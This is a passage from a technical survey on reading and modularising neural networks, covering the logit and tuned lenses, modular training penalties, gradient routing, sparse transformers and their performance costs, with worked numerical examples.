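The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads a prediction from an earlier layer without changing the network. It compares the hidden state after that layer with each token's list of numbers, as if all the remaining updates were zero. In GPT-2, these predictions converge fairly steadily on the final one over successive layers.

The logit lens works badly in some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also systematically favoured some tokens over others, with a measured bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the bias between the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family is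 0.0068 bits. The likely reason is a version of the T and T⁻¹ problem, in which an early layer can hold the right information in different coordinates from those the output comparison uses.

The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a matrix A and a list of numbers b for each layer and applying the logit lens to A·h + b. Training adjusts A and b until the lens's probabilities match those of the final layer, while the network's weights stay frozen. This is self-distillation in which only the readout is trained, so the tuned lens, like the logit lens, reads the network without changing it. Other readouts are trained on labels, but the tuned lens is trained on the network's final output, so training doesn't encourage the lens to learn facts the network lacks. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of lenses in under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the tuned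 lens's predictions were better and much less biased than the logit lens's.

Vicuna 13B is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 13B, and a lens trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well on Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna itself. An engineer could therefore use one lens to compare a network before and after a modest repair.

Belrose and colleagues came close to tracing a fault when they gave models prompts whose worked examples contained wrong answers. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the tuned lens's predictions peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The predictions showed roughly where a better answer gave way to a worse one, but not what the later layers did to it. The lens also detected prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in an input, perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But this kind of detection doesn't require readable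 intermediate outputs, since a standard statistical check on the activations of one middle layer, which can't be read as a prediction, did worse than the lens on only one task.

*SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reads a network's intermediate layers by keeping a chosen layer's hidden states for only two positions, the start of the text and the last token of the prompt, and running these through the remaining layers. The readout involves no training and changes no weights, although the team had lightly fine-tuned the models for the tasks beforehand.

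At layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, SimLens answered 84.9% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, while direct decoding at the same layer scored 0.0%. Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so the outputs of direct decoding can't have been yes-or-no guesses. Across six combinations of older models and tasks, SimLens averaged 68.4% at its best layer, compared with 25.2% for direct decoding at the same layer. On three newer models, the best-layer accuracies of SimLens and the logit lens differed by at most about a percentage point, but SimLens could read the answer some layers sooner.

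The 84.9% and the 0.0% come from the same activations, so a blank readout is weak evidence that a layer lacks the answer. A good SimLens score means that two positions at layer 16 held enough information for the later layers to produce the answer. It doesn't mean that the network had already determined the answer by then, because the later layers still do part of the computation.

### Training with intermediate predictions

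LayerSkip (Elhoushi et al., 2024) trains a network so that early exits work better. During training, it randomly skips layers, with later layers skipped more often, and adds a loss for predictions made from earlier layers through the model's single output layer. When the model generates text, the early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them. This speeds up generation, but the check only compares an early answer with the final one, so it doesn't expose mistakes that both share.

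*DISTILLLENS* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher network's logit-lens predictions as training targets for a smaller student. The team noticed that a student trained only on the teacher's final output agreed with it at the last layer but diverged in the hidden layers, as the argument about T and T⁻¹ allows. They therefore added a loss for the difference between the two networks' logit-lens predictions at several depths, using a symmetric measure that penalises both too much and too little probability. For instance, layer 2 of a 12-layer student learns from layer 8 of a 48-layer teacher.

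The method uses the teacher's intermediate predictions to train the student and leaves the teacher unchanged. A GPT-2 student with 120 million weights scored 21.12 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers, compared with 17.74 after standard distillation. For a student from the Llama family, the score rose from 23.82 to 25.48, while the best competing method reached 24.56. These results show that intermediate predictions carry useful training information, but because ROUGE-L measures only the finished text, they leave open whether the student's hidden layers now do what the teacher's do.

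In *LoOPSD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a teacher from the student's own weights by running one block of consecutive layers twice. They try many blocks on labelled questions and keep the one that helps most. The student, which runs each layer once, then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on text the student generated. They repeat the search and the training until no block helps.

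With a limit of 400 tokens for reasoning, LoOPSD raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems from 42.30% to 79.61%. A rival method that only prompts the teacher to be concise reached 76.65%. Much of the gain may therefore come from finishing within the limit. The repeated block also matters, since in a stricter test on a larger model, with a limit of 128 tokens, LoOPSD reached 50.87% while the same training without the repetition reached 26.38%.

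LoOPSD changes the weights but supervises only the final output. When Fan and colleagues applied the logit lens after training, on a set of logic problems, the trained and original models gave similar readouts in the early layers, and the gains appeared in the later ones. The improvement may still have come from a change in an early layer that becomes visible to the lens only after later layers have processed the result.

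### Training modules against a teacher's modules

All these methods train or read a network as one piece. *Deep Incubation* (2022) describes a way to train the parts separately. The method first trains a small "meta" network with one layer for each planned module. For each module, it then replaces the corresponding layer with the full-sized module and trains only that module, keeping the rest of the meta network frozen. The modules train independently, so they can run on different machines. The last step joins them and fine-tunes the whole network. The paper claims large gains over end-to-end training in accuracy, computing time and the amount of data needed.

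In *m2mKD*, Lo, Liang and colleagues (2024) added a teacher, a 632-million-weight image network that they trained with Deep Incubation in ten modules of three or four layers each. Once assembled, it reached 81.8% on ImageNet. For each module position, they built two hybrids from the meta network, one containing the teacher's module and the other a much smaller student module. They then trained the student module on the correct labels and the KL divergence between the two hybrids' outputs, freezing everything else except thin linear layers that fitted the module to its neighbours.

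The students were modular networks, which are hard to train from scratch. Compared with end-to-end training alone, the method improved accuracy by up to 5.6% on a reduced version of ImageNet and by up to 4.2% on a test of unusual renderings such as drawings. A mixture of experts gained 3.5% on the full ImageNet.

The frozen meta network is attractive for local repair because it gives every module the same neighbours during training, which prevents co-adaptation. In principle, an engineer could retrain one module in the same setting and put it back. But Lo and colleagues then discard the fitting layers and train the assembled student end to end, so the modules can co-adapt and the interface they learned with no longer exists. The reported accuracy gains are for networks that have been through this last stage. They are evidence that separate training is a good start for a modular network, but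 not that its parts remain separable.

The modules also have no assigned functions. Lo and colleagues paired each teacher module with the student module at the same relative depth, citing research that found blocks at similar depths in different networks to be functionally equivalent. The pairing is reasonable, but it still gives no way to specify what a particular module, such as the fourth, should output.

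### From a readable answer to an explanation

The digit network shows how an exit head can mislead. If an engineer attaches one to the reader and trains it by self-distillation, the head learns to add the two digits itself, because both the labels and the network's final outputs are sums. Its high accuracy would suggest that the reader can add, when the reader only recognises digits. If the head gives a wrong sum, the engineer has some evidence that the fault arose before the adder but, as with a monolithic network, can't tell a misread digit from a wrong addition.

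A more powerful readout may compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) train the same readout on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Such a model may reconstruct the original text from the activations and infer its answer from that text, without revealing anything about how the other model processed it. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn that the tuned lens may obscure intermediate steps because it learns to match the final answer.

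The Jacobian lens is meant to read those steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculate how a small change in a layer's hidden state would shift the final hidden state at the same position and all later ones, then average the result over a thousand prompts. Applying this average to an activation gives the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to count to five and introspect, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The lens can only identify concepts that fit in one token, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

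A readout of any kind can also find information that the network never uses. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 3), two copies of the same fact, and later layers use only the first number. An exit head that reads the second is perfectly accurate and irrelevant to the final answer. Erasing what the head reads would reveal this. If w is the direction it reads, the erased state is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)·w

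For w = (0, 1) this gives (3, 0), and the final answer stays the same. For w = (1, 0) it gives (0, 3), and the answer changes. A changed answer is good evidence that the network uses the erased information, provided the erasure removed nothing else. An unchanged answer is less conclusive, because if later layers took the larger of the two numbers, erasing either one would have no effect even though the network uses both. Barez and colleagues therefore also describe a complementary test called patching, in which an experimenter copies what the readout detects from one input's activations into another's and checks whether the final output changes accordingly.

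Belrose and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the tuned lens. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a small language model, they searched for the directions whose erasure most changed the lens's predictions. They then erased the same directions in the model itself and ran the remaining layers. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's predictions also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none affected the lens but not the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with those from another input, then compared the changes in the lens's prediction and the model's final output. These changes matched more closely in later layers, and at every depth they matched somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

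This is solid evidence that the tuned lens reads information the model uses, at least in small models. It is weaker support for using the lens to trace faults, because agreement is lowest in the early layers, where an engineer would most want to catch a mistake before later layers build on it.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part of a model's activations that the Jacobian lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently and processed its input, but did worse at more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" began to appear in the readouts. Erasing the corresponding representations largely reversed the improvement. Some of what the lens displays therefore affects behaviour, but a single readout on a new input would need its own test.

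None of these interventions shows that a section defined by depth performs a single function. An experimenter could test this by patching one property, such as the identity of the first digit, from one input into another at each layer in turn. If the section alone turned that property into the next result, a patch should change the final answer when made before the section but not after it. An effect that faded over many layers on both sides of the boundary would mean that the boundary split a single process.

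Some of Belrose and colleagues' measurements suggest gradual change, though they did not run this test. In Pythia 12B, the statistics of the hidden states drift smoothly with depth, apart from a jump near the start when two unusually large values appear. A lens trained for one layer also usually works on its neighbours with only a modest loss. Cutting the network at equal intervals would then be convenient for training but an arbitrary guide to what each part does. Parameter decomposition instead searches the trained weights for parts that do separate jobs, wherever they lie in the network.

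## Experiments that separate modules without naming them, and what separation costs

Engineers can encourage separate parts to form during training, instead of searching for them afterwards, and leave open what each part will do. This needs no concept labels and doesn't assume that a network divides naturally into equal slices of depth. Different methods penalise or forbid weights between groups of neurons, long connections, neurons that several classes share, or changes that certain data would make to certain weights. Each restriction removes something the network could otherwise have used, so most of these experiments also measure a loss of performance.

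### Penalising weights between groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k groups before training starts. Their measure of separation, clusterability, is the share of the squared weights that connect neurons in the same group:

C = (sum of w² within groups) / (sum of all w²)

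C is 1 when no weight crosses between groups and about 1/k when the weights are random. For example, four sending neurons, a₁ to a₄, and four receiving neurons, b₁ to b₄, can be split into two groups, with neurons 1 and 2 on each side in one group and neurons 3 and 4 in the other.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

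The squared weights within the first group sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 15, and those within the second group sum to 4 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 15. Two weights connect different groups, the 2 from a₂ to b₃ and the 1 from a₄ to b₂, and their squares sum to 5. So C = 30/35 ≈ 0.857. Deleting the larger of these two weights would raise C to 30/31 ≈ 0.968, while deleting the smaller would raise it only to 30/34 ≈ 0.882.

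Training then minimises the usual error minus a reward for separation:

L = cross-entropy − λC

The team used values of 20 and 40 for λ. At 40, raising C by 0.06 lowers the loss by 2.4, which is more than the drop from guessing among ten classes (ln 10 ≈ 2.3) to predicting perfectly. This strong pressure works even on groups that mean nothing at the start. The team formed them by cutting each layer into equal blocks of consecutive neurons. Choosing the groups more cleverly gave a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappeared during training.

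C measures wiring, so it can rise without any change in what the network computes. Many networks pass each neuron's total through a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, multiplying everything that feeds a₂ by 10 and dividing a₂'s outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same but raises C for this matrix from 0.857 to 25.05/26.09 ≈ 0.960. A score near 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that little information crosses between groups, although a score of exactly 1 does guarantee that none crosses in that layer, because a weight of zero transmits nothing.

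Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number. The transformer solved the task fully with every component separated. It appears to have learned the same method, based on sines and cosines, that other researchers had found in ordinary networks.

On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, they divided the network into four groups. They switched off the other three groups to test whether one was sufficient to recognise a class, and switched off only that group to test whether it was necessary. One group was both sufficient and necessary for deer, and another was both for trucks. When they removed the weights that each class could do without, the ordinary network needed 61% more weights per class on average than the separated one. Part of this difference may come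 from the separation itself, since dividing a layer into four fully separate groups leaves only a quarter of its weights before any pruning.

The separated network's accuracy was above 95% for every class. This figure may refer to the training images, since VGG16, a far larger network, gets only about 92% or 93% on unseen CIFAR-10 images.

Separation was also easy to induce in small language models. Two rounds of fine-tuning raised C in Pythia-70m from 0.60 to 0.98 for two groups and from 0.12 to 0.95 for eight. The results were less encouraging when the team repeated the switching-off test on GPT-2 small with four groups, counting only predictions that the intact model got right. Roughly 30% of these predictions needed more than one group after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 1% after separation.

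This result is weak evidence of specialisation because, for many predictions in the separated model, any one of three of the four groups was sufficient on its own. Either the groups are closer to spare copies than to specialists, or the rest of the network did most of the computation. Both would make faults harder to trace, because a faulty group could go unnoticed while the others compensated for it.

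Golechha and colleagues found no drop in overall performance on the models and tasks they tried. They leave it to future work to measure how performance falls as separation increases on harder tasks and larger models.

### Penalising long connections

Fixing the groups in advance is arbitrary, and a penalty on distance avoids it. In brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced, every neuron has a position on a plane, and training adds a cost for each connection:

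cost = λ · Σ (length of connection) × |weight|

A weight of 2 over a distance of 3 adds the same penalty as a weight of 6 over a distance of 1. The penalty is therefore lower when strongly connected neurons are close together, and groups can form wherever they suit the task. Changing weights gradually can leave neurons that work well together far apart, so the program also periodically swaps two neurons in the same layer if that lowers the penalty. The neurons keep their weights when they are swapped, so the network's output doesn't change.

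The method did well on formulas with a known structure. When one output depended only on x₂ and x₄ and another only on x₁ and x₃, the network split into two disconnected parts. A harder case was

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

A person would first compute the sum under the root and then take the root. In the trained network, one layer had a single active neuron left, and its activation closely tracked that sum. The network had produced a readable intermediate output that nobody had labelled or asked for. Liu and colleagues knew what to compare the neuron with because they knew the formula, but an engineer working on photographs or text would have no such formula.

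Liu and colleagues' network for modular addition shows that parts can look separate and still be hard to repair separately. It formed three distinct modules, visible in a drawing of its connections. Knocking out one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on which one. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to majority voting, but a comfortable majority would survive the loss of one voter. When such a network gives a wrong total, an engineer can't tell from the drawing which module caused the error.

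Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as "no or modest". Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, so the number of errors rose by a third. On three formula tasks, the prediction error rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, though it stayed small in absolute terms.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and reward. Their agents moved through small grids, looking for a key or avoiding obstacles. They penalised long connections during the first 4 million steps of training, removed the weakest weights and neurons, and trained for another 2 million steps without the penalty. They then used a program to find groups with dense internal connections and merge them when that improved two scores. One score measures how isolated the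 groups are, and the other measures how well the wiring matches which neurons tend to be active together.

The modules it found matched directions of movement. The team disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. In a network with weaker separation between modules, disabling one module cut vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut horizontal moves by only 42%.

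In the grids with obstacles, an agent with a disabled module reached its goal less often, but its actions did not fail at a higher rate, and the remaining modules still produced sensible actions. Reversing the sign of a module's weights did more damage than disabling it, because the agent then moved the wrong way instead of hardly moving in the direction the module controlled. In the key-finding task, vertical moves normally succeeded 37 times for each failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 with the module disabled and to 1 to 103 with its signs reversed. So a faulty module can do much more harm than a missing one, even when it is well separated.

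When modules appeared, the agents' success rates were 11.4% and 12.5% lower in the two obstacle tasks and 0.8% lower in the key-finding task. Training took 17% longer, but the finished networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer weights.

Soligo and colleagues also found and corrected a real fault. Their network for the video game Pong formed only one module, but it was sparse enough to show a strong connection from the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always follows the ball, so the agent had learned to watch the opponent and would have failed against a player who moved differently. The team removed that input and retrained the whole network, and performance dropped only slightly.

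### Penalising neurons that classes share

Software engineers who study modular networks mostly want parts they can reuse, and for a classifier the natural part is whatever recognises one class. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, present a method called MODA that encourages such parts by penalising activations instead of weights. It adds three terms to the usual loss:

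L = cross-entropy + 1.0 × affinity + 1.0 × dispersion + 0.3 × compactness

The affinity term penalises different activation patterns for two images of the same class, and the dispersion term penalises similar patterns for images of different classes. Both compare patterns by the angle between them, so (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) count as identical, while (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) count as completely different. The compactness term penalises total activation, which pushes weakly active neurons to zero.

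After training, the module for a class consists of all neurons that are active for at least 90% of that class's training images. A neuron can belong to several modules, so a module may not have weights of its own. How much the modules overlap determines whether an engineer could repair one without changing the others.

Across fifteen combinations of network and dataset, MODA averaged 83.7% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training. Some losses were larger, such as a drop from 93.4% to 90.9% for the ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10. MODA also took 33% longer to train with the same number of passes through the data.

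The amount of sharing varied greatly. The table shows the average module size and the average overlap between two modules, both as a percentage of the network's total weights.

| Network and data | Module size | Overlap of two modules |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| VGG16, 100 dog breeds | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| ResNet18, 100 random ImageNet classes | 98.2 | 97.4 |
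| ResNet18, 100 dog breeds | 99.1 | 99.1 |

Small modules can still overlap heavily. For VGG16 on dog breeds, about 94% of a typical module is also in any other given module (7.4 out of 7.9). ResNet18's modules hardly separated on the larger images, even when Ngo and colleagues picked the classes at random, so the similarity of dog breeds can't be the only reason for the overlap.

The overlap between modules also depends on depth. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the modules overlapped by more than 99% in the first three convolutional layers, which detect features such as edges, and by less than 0.15% in the last three. An engineer could change the late layers of the "cat" module with little risk to "truck", but a fault in edge detection would affect every class.

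NeMo, from Bi, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NeMo*, extends this kind of training to transformers that classify images. A small extra network beside each layer produces a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the layer's outputs and can switch neurons off. Training rewards similar masks within a class and different masks between classes through a single term:

loss = −ln( s / (s + d) )

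Here s grows exponentially with the similarity of masks within a class, and d with the similarity of masks between classes. With NeMo's settings, similarities of 0.9 within classes and 0.1 between them give a loss of about 0.02. If the similarity between classes rises to 0.5, the loss rises to about 0.13.

Average accuracy fell from 88.27% to 87.04% for transformers, which is 10% more errors, and from 93.50% to 92.59% for convolutional networks, which is 14% more. Transformer modules kept an average of 11.6% of the neurons, not counting the first block of layers, which Bi and colleagues left whole.

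These methods are useful when someone needs only part of a classifier. A transformer cut down to two of its ten classes needed 83% less computation per image. However, Bi and colleagues give every assembled network a new final layer and then fine-tune it, which lets its parts adjust to each other again. Ngo and colleagues skip that step. Their reassembled VGG16 networks averaged 94.5% accuracy on subsets of the CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network.

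### Restricting which data change which weights

Gradient routing leaves the wiring alone and restricts learning instead. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The method multiplies the change that an example would make to a weight by a mask m, which depends on both:

new w = old w − (step size) × m × (gradient for w)

Suppose a language model has a general block of weights, A, and a smaller block, B, set aside for biology. When the training program reaches a text labelled as biology, it sets m to 0 for A and 1 for B, so the text changes only the weights in B. The model still uses both blocks to make predictions. After training, an engineer can delete B, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology if the method has worked.

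The labels don't have to be complete. Once B handles biology well, it also responds to unlabelled biology texts, and much of the learning from those texts happens in B. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It is the main advantage over filtering biology out of the training data, because any text the filter missed would train the whole network.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a refined version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). In one experiment, they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their method kept more of the wanted knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of forgetting. Retraining the model to recover its biology also took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method, which fine-tunes a finished model to suppress a subject.

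The method requires more of its designers than a penalty on wiring does because, as Soligo and colleagues point out, someone must specify in advance which weights and which data belong together. Each block therefore has a known subject, unlike the groups in GPT-2. But dividing the blocks by data guarantees nothing about the values that pass between them, and the general weights can come to rely on B's outputs in ways nobody can read. Deleting B also tests only removal, which is easier than correcting one mistaken belief about biology and keeping the rest.

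### Restricting exchange inside a language model

In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, using several parallel heads that each work on their own slice of the hidden state. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their updates to the same hidden state, which makes it hard to tell where a value came from.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the hidden state into two streams. Only attention adds to the token stream, and only the feed-forward layers add to the context stream. The separation applies mostly to writing, because the feed-forward layers and the part of attention that computes the attention weights both read the sum of the two streams.

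They also restrict how heads exchange information. Dense mixing lets any number in one head's slice affect any number in another's, while independent mixing lets nothing cross between heads. With Kronecker mixing, a head can receive another head's slice only as a whole, multiplied by a single weight. If one head holds (1, 2), another holds (3, 4) and the weight between them is 0.5, the first head ends up with (1 + 1.5, 2 + 2) = (2.5, 4). With six heads, Kronecker mixing uses 36 weights, which a person can read in a small table, compared with 266,256 for dense mixing.

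The models, trained on school teaching materials, had 29 million weights by one count in the paper and about 23 million by another. The measure of lost performance is validation loss, the average penalty for errors in predicting the next token in text held back from training.

| Mixing | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker in attention, dense elsewhere | 2.48 | 2.5% |
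| Independent in attention, dense elsewhere | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent throughout | 2.62 | about 8% |

A loss of 2.42 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11.2 equally likely tokens (e^2.42), and a loss of 2.62 corresponds to 13.7 tokens. Most of the increase in loss comes from separating the feed-forward layers.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to tell how much separation hurts performance. First, the dense baseline already has two streams. In a separate test, with a different vocabulary and less training, a single stream reached 2.58 and two streams reached 2.67, which is 3.5% higher, so an ordinary transformer would probably have beaten the dense baseline too. Second, the restricted models are smaller. Independent mixing leaves a projection with a sixth of its weights, so part of the 8% may come from the reduced size rather than from separation.

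The losses also vary between experiments by more than the 2.5% effect. In a test of different numbers of heads, Kerce and Fox report a loss of 2.84 for a six-head model with Kronecker mixing, but the table above lists 2.48 for the same kind of mixing, vocabulary size and number of passes through the data. Some other setting must have differed. Comparisons within one table are still informative, but 2.5% is a small difference, and it comes from one set of small models.

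In the head test, going from 4 heads to 16 lowered the loss slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80, while the heads' attention patterns became much more distinct from each other. So more distinct parts don't always mean worse predictions. But a distinctive pattern shows only that a head looks at different words from the other heads, and it may still be impossible to say what the head does with them.

In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues imposed a more drastic restriction. They trained language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The design has no groups. They wanted the connections used in a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, to form a circuit small enough to read in full. They succeeded on several such tasks, but estimated that these models need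 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. The survey of readable language models by Gao and colleagues notes that, in general, strong sparsity makes training harder and can limit what a network can express.

### From loss to compute

A rise of a few per cent in loss sounds harmless, but the power laws that relate loss to compute have small exponents. Assume, for illustration, that

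loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

A design whose loss is higher by a fraction r then needs (1 + r)^(1/0.05) = (1 + r)²⁰ times the compute to make up the difference. That is 1.025²⁰ ≈ 1.6 times for Kronecker mixing and 1.08²⁰ ≈ 4.7 times for fully independent mixing. If the 3.5% penalty for the second stream also applies and the penalties multiply, these become about 3.3 and 9 times.

These numbers depend heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.07, near the top of the range Madsen and colleagues measured for small models, 2.5% corresponds to 1.4 times the compute and 8% to 3 times.

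The formula also ignores irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training can remove because text is partly unpredictable. If this part is 1.0 of the baseline's 2.42, the increase of 0.06 for Kronecker mixing is 4.2% of the remaining 1.42, and the increase of 0.20 for independent mixing is 14%. With the same exponent, the multiples would be 2.3 and 14. A curve fitted with an irreducible part usually has a larger exponent, which lowers these multiples. The conversion therefore gives only a rough sense of scale. It also assumes that separated networks improve with compute at the same rate as ordinary ones, which can't be established from Kerce and Fox's small models.

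### Whether the comparisons were fair

A fair test of how much separation reduces performance would compare designs with and without it, using the same data, number of weights and compute. None of the published comparisons of the penalties and restrictions above matched all three exactly.

| Work | Reported cost | Data | Weights | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues, language models | No figure | Same | Same at the start | Slightly more |
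| Liu and colleagues | 0.5 points on digits | Same | Same at the start | More, for the swaps |
| Soligo and colleagues | 0.8% to 12.5% of success rate | Agents gather their own | Far fewer at the end | 17% more time |
| Ngo and colleagues | 0.2 points on average | Same | Same | 33% more time |
| Bi and colleagues | 0.9 to 1.2 points | Same | Extra for the masks | More, for the masks |
| Kerce and Fox | 2.5% to 8% of loss | Same | Fewer | Less per pass |

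Ngo and colleagues may understate how much separating modules hurts performance, because an ordinary network given a third more training time might have improved further. Kerce and Fox may overstate the loss, because a smaller dense network would have been the right baseline for their restricted ones. That comparison would take little compute at this scale, and it would separate the effect of isolation from the effect of having fewer weights.

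Separate modules can be expected to need more computation even in a perfectly fair test, because they repeat work that a shared network does once. The more their jobs have in common, the more work they repeat. For example, one of Liu and colleagues' tasks asks for three outputs: x₁², x₁² + x₂², and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². A network that shares its parts can compute three squares and reuse them, while a network with a fully separate module for each output has to compute six (1 + 2 + 3). Liu and colleagues' method allowed sharing, and the resulting network kept only three active neurons in one layer, one for each square.

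### What separation can save

Separation can also reduce later training, however. FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Shi et al., 2025), is a mixture of experts whose owners can add or remove experts after training. The developers first train one expert on public data and freeze it. Each organisation with private data then trains its own expert alongside the frozen one, without seeing anyone else's data. Because every new expert trains with the same frozen expert, the developers can combine them into a working model without joint training. Removing an expert immediately withdraws the contribution of its data.

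Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion weights, a thousand times as many as the dual-stream models. FlexOlmo outperformed a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data together with the same compute. This is the strongest evidence that modules can be separated at a useful scale without a large loss in performance. However, the experts divide the work by data source, much as in gradient routing. That suits a data owner who wants to withdraw, but a fault such as poor arithmetic may involve several experts as well as the public one.

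Boopathy and colleagues claim in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) that modular networks can need far less data than monolithic ones. The digit network from the start of this subject illustrates the idea. A program that memorises sums of n digits as whole pictures has to see 10ⁿ combinations, which is 100 for two digits and a million for six. One that reads each digit separately has to learn only ten digits, however many it adds. Boopathy and colleagues derive a similar result for neural networks on tasks with a modular structure. As the task gains dimensions, the number of examples a monolithic network needs grows exponentially, while the number a modular network needs stays the same. They also devised a training rule that helps modular networks exploit this, and it improved results on artificial tasks, including ones that combine several small photographs.

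If the result carried over to ordinary data, the saving could far outweigh the need for 1.6 or even 4.7 times as much compute. The result holds when the task splits into parts and the network's modules line up with them. Sums of digits meet that condition by design. Ordinary text may not, and a penalty on wiring does not guarantee finding the right split even where one exists, as the nearly interchangeable groups in GPT-2 suggest.

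## Measurements of networks trained in the ordinary way

If ordinary training already produced separable parts, engineers would not need special designs or penalties. They could find the parts in a trained network and repair one, without giving up any accuracy to make the network modular. Researchers have looked for such parts in the wiring, groups of neurons, single neurons and the weights themselves.

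A part of a network can be called separable because its meaning is readable, because it interacts little with the rest of the network, or because an engineer can change it without side effects. None of these properties guarantees the others. Edge detectors in an image classifier are easy to read but are used for every class, and Liu and colleagues' modules for modular addition looked separate but would be hard to repair individually. Fine-tuning can sometimes correct one behaviour with few side effects even when nobody has identified the network's parts.

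### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the links between them. A clustering program divided the neurons into groups, and the researchers scored the division by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ (strength of links leaving the group) / (strength of all links of the group's neurons)

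The sum runs over the groups, and a low n-cut means the groups are well separated. In the earlier example of eight neurons in two groups, the weights inside each group add up to 7, and the weights between the groups add up to 3. A link inside a group counts at both of its ends, so each group's total is 7 + 7 + 3 = 17, and the n-cut is 3/17 + 3/17 ≈ 0.35. Two groups chosen without regard to the wiring would have an n-cut of about 1.

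A few large weights can produce clusters by accident, so the team also shuffled each network's weights and clustered the result. Trained networks were usually more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more so than their own shuffled copies. Ordinary training therefore tends to leave some grouping in the wiring. But a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copy and still have strong links between its groups. The n-cut, like Golechha and colleagues' clusterability score, also measures only wiring.

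In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for the weights that a trained network uses for one part of its task, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply. They froze the network and trained a mask of zeros and ones over its individual weights for that subtask, with a penalty for every weight the mask kept. The remaining weights are roughly the ones the subtask needs, and comparing the masks for two subtasks shows how many weights the subtasks share.

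The networks tended to use different weights for different operations, but they rarely reused weights when they had to perform the same operation more than once. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers largely learned addition twice. The two adders interacted little, which should make each one easier to repair separately, but if both had learned the same mistake about carrying, an engineer would have to find and fix it in both places.

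### Dividing a classifier by class

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a formal test of whether a trained classifier can be split into smaller components, one for each class. They call a network decomposable if the components meet these conditions:

- Near the boundary between two classes, the reassembled network disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
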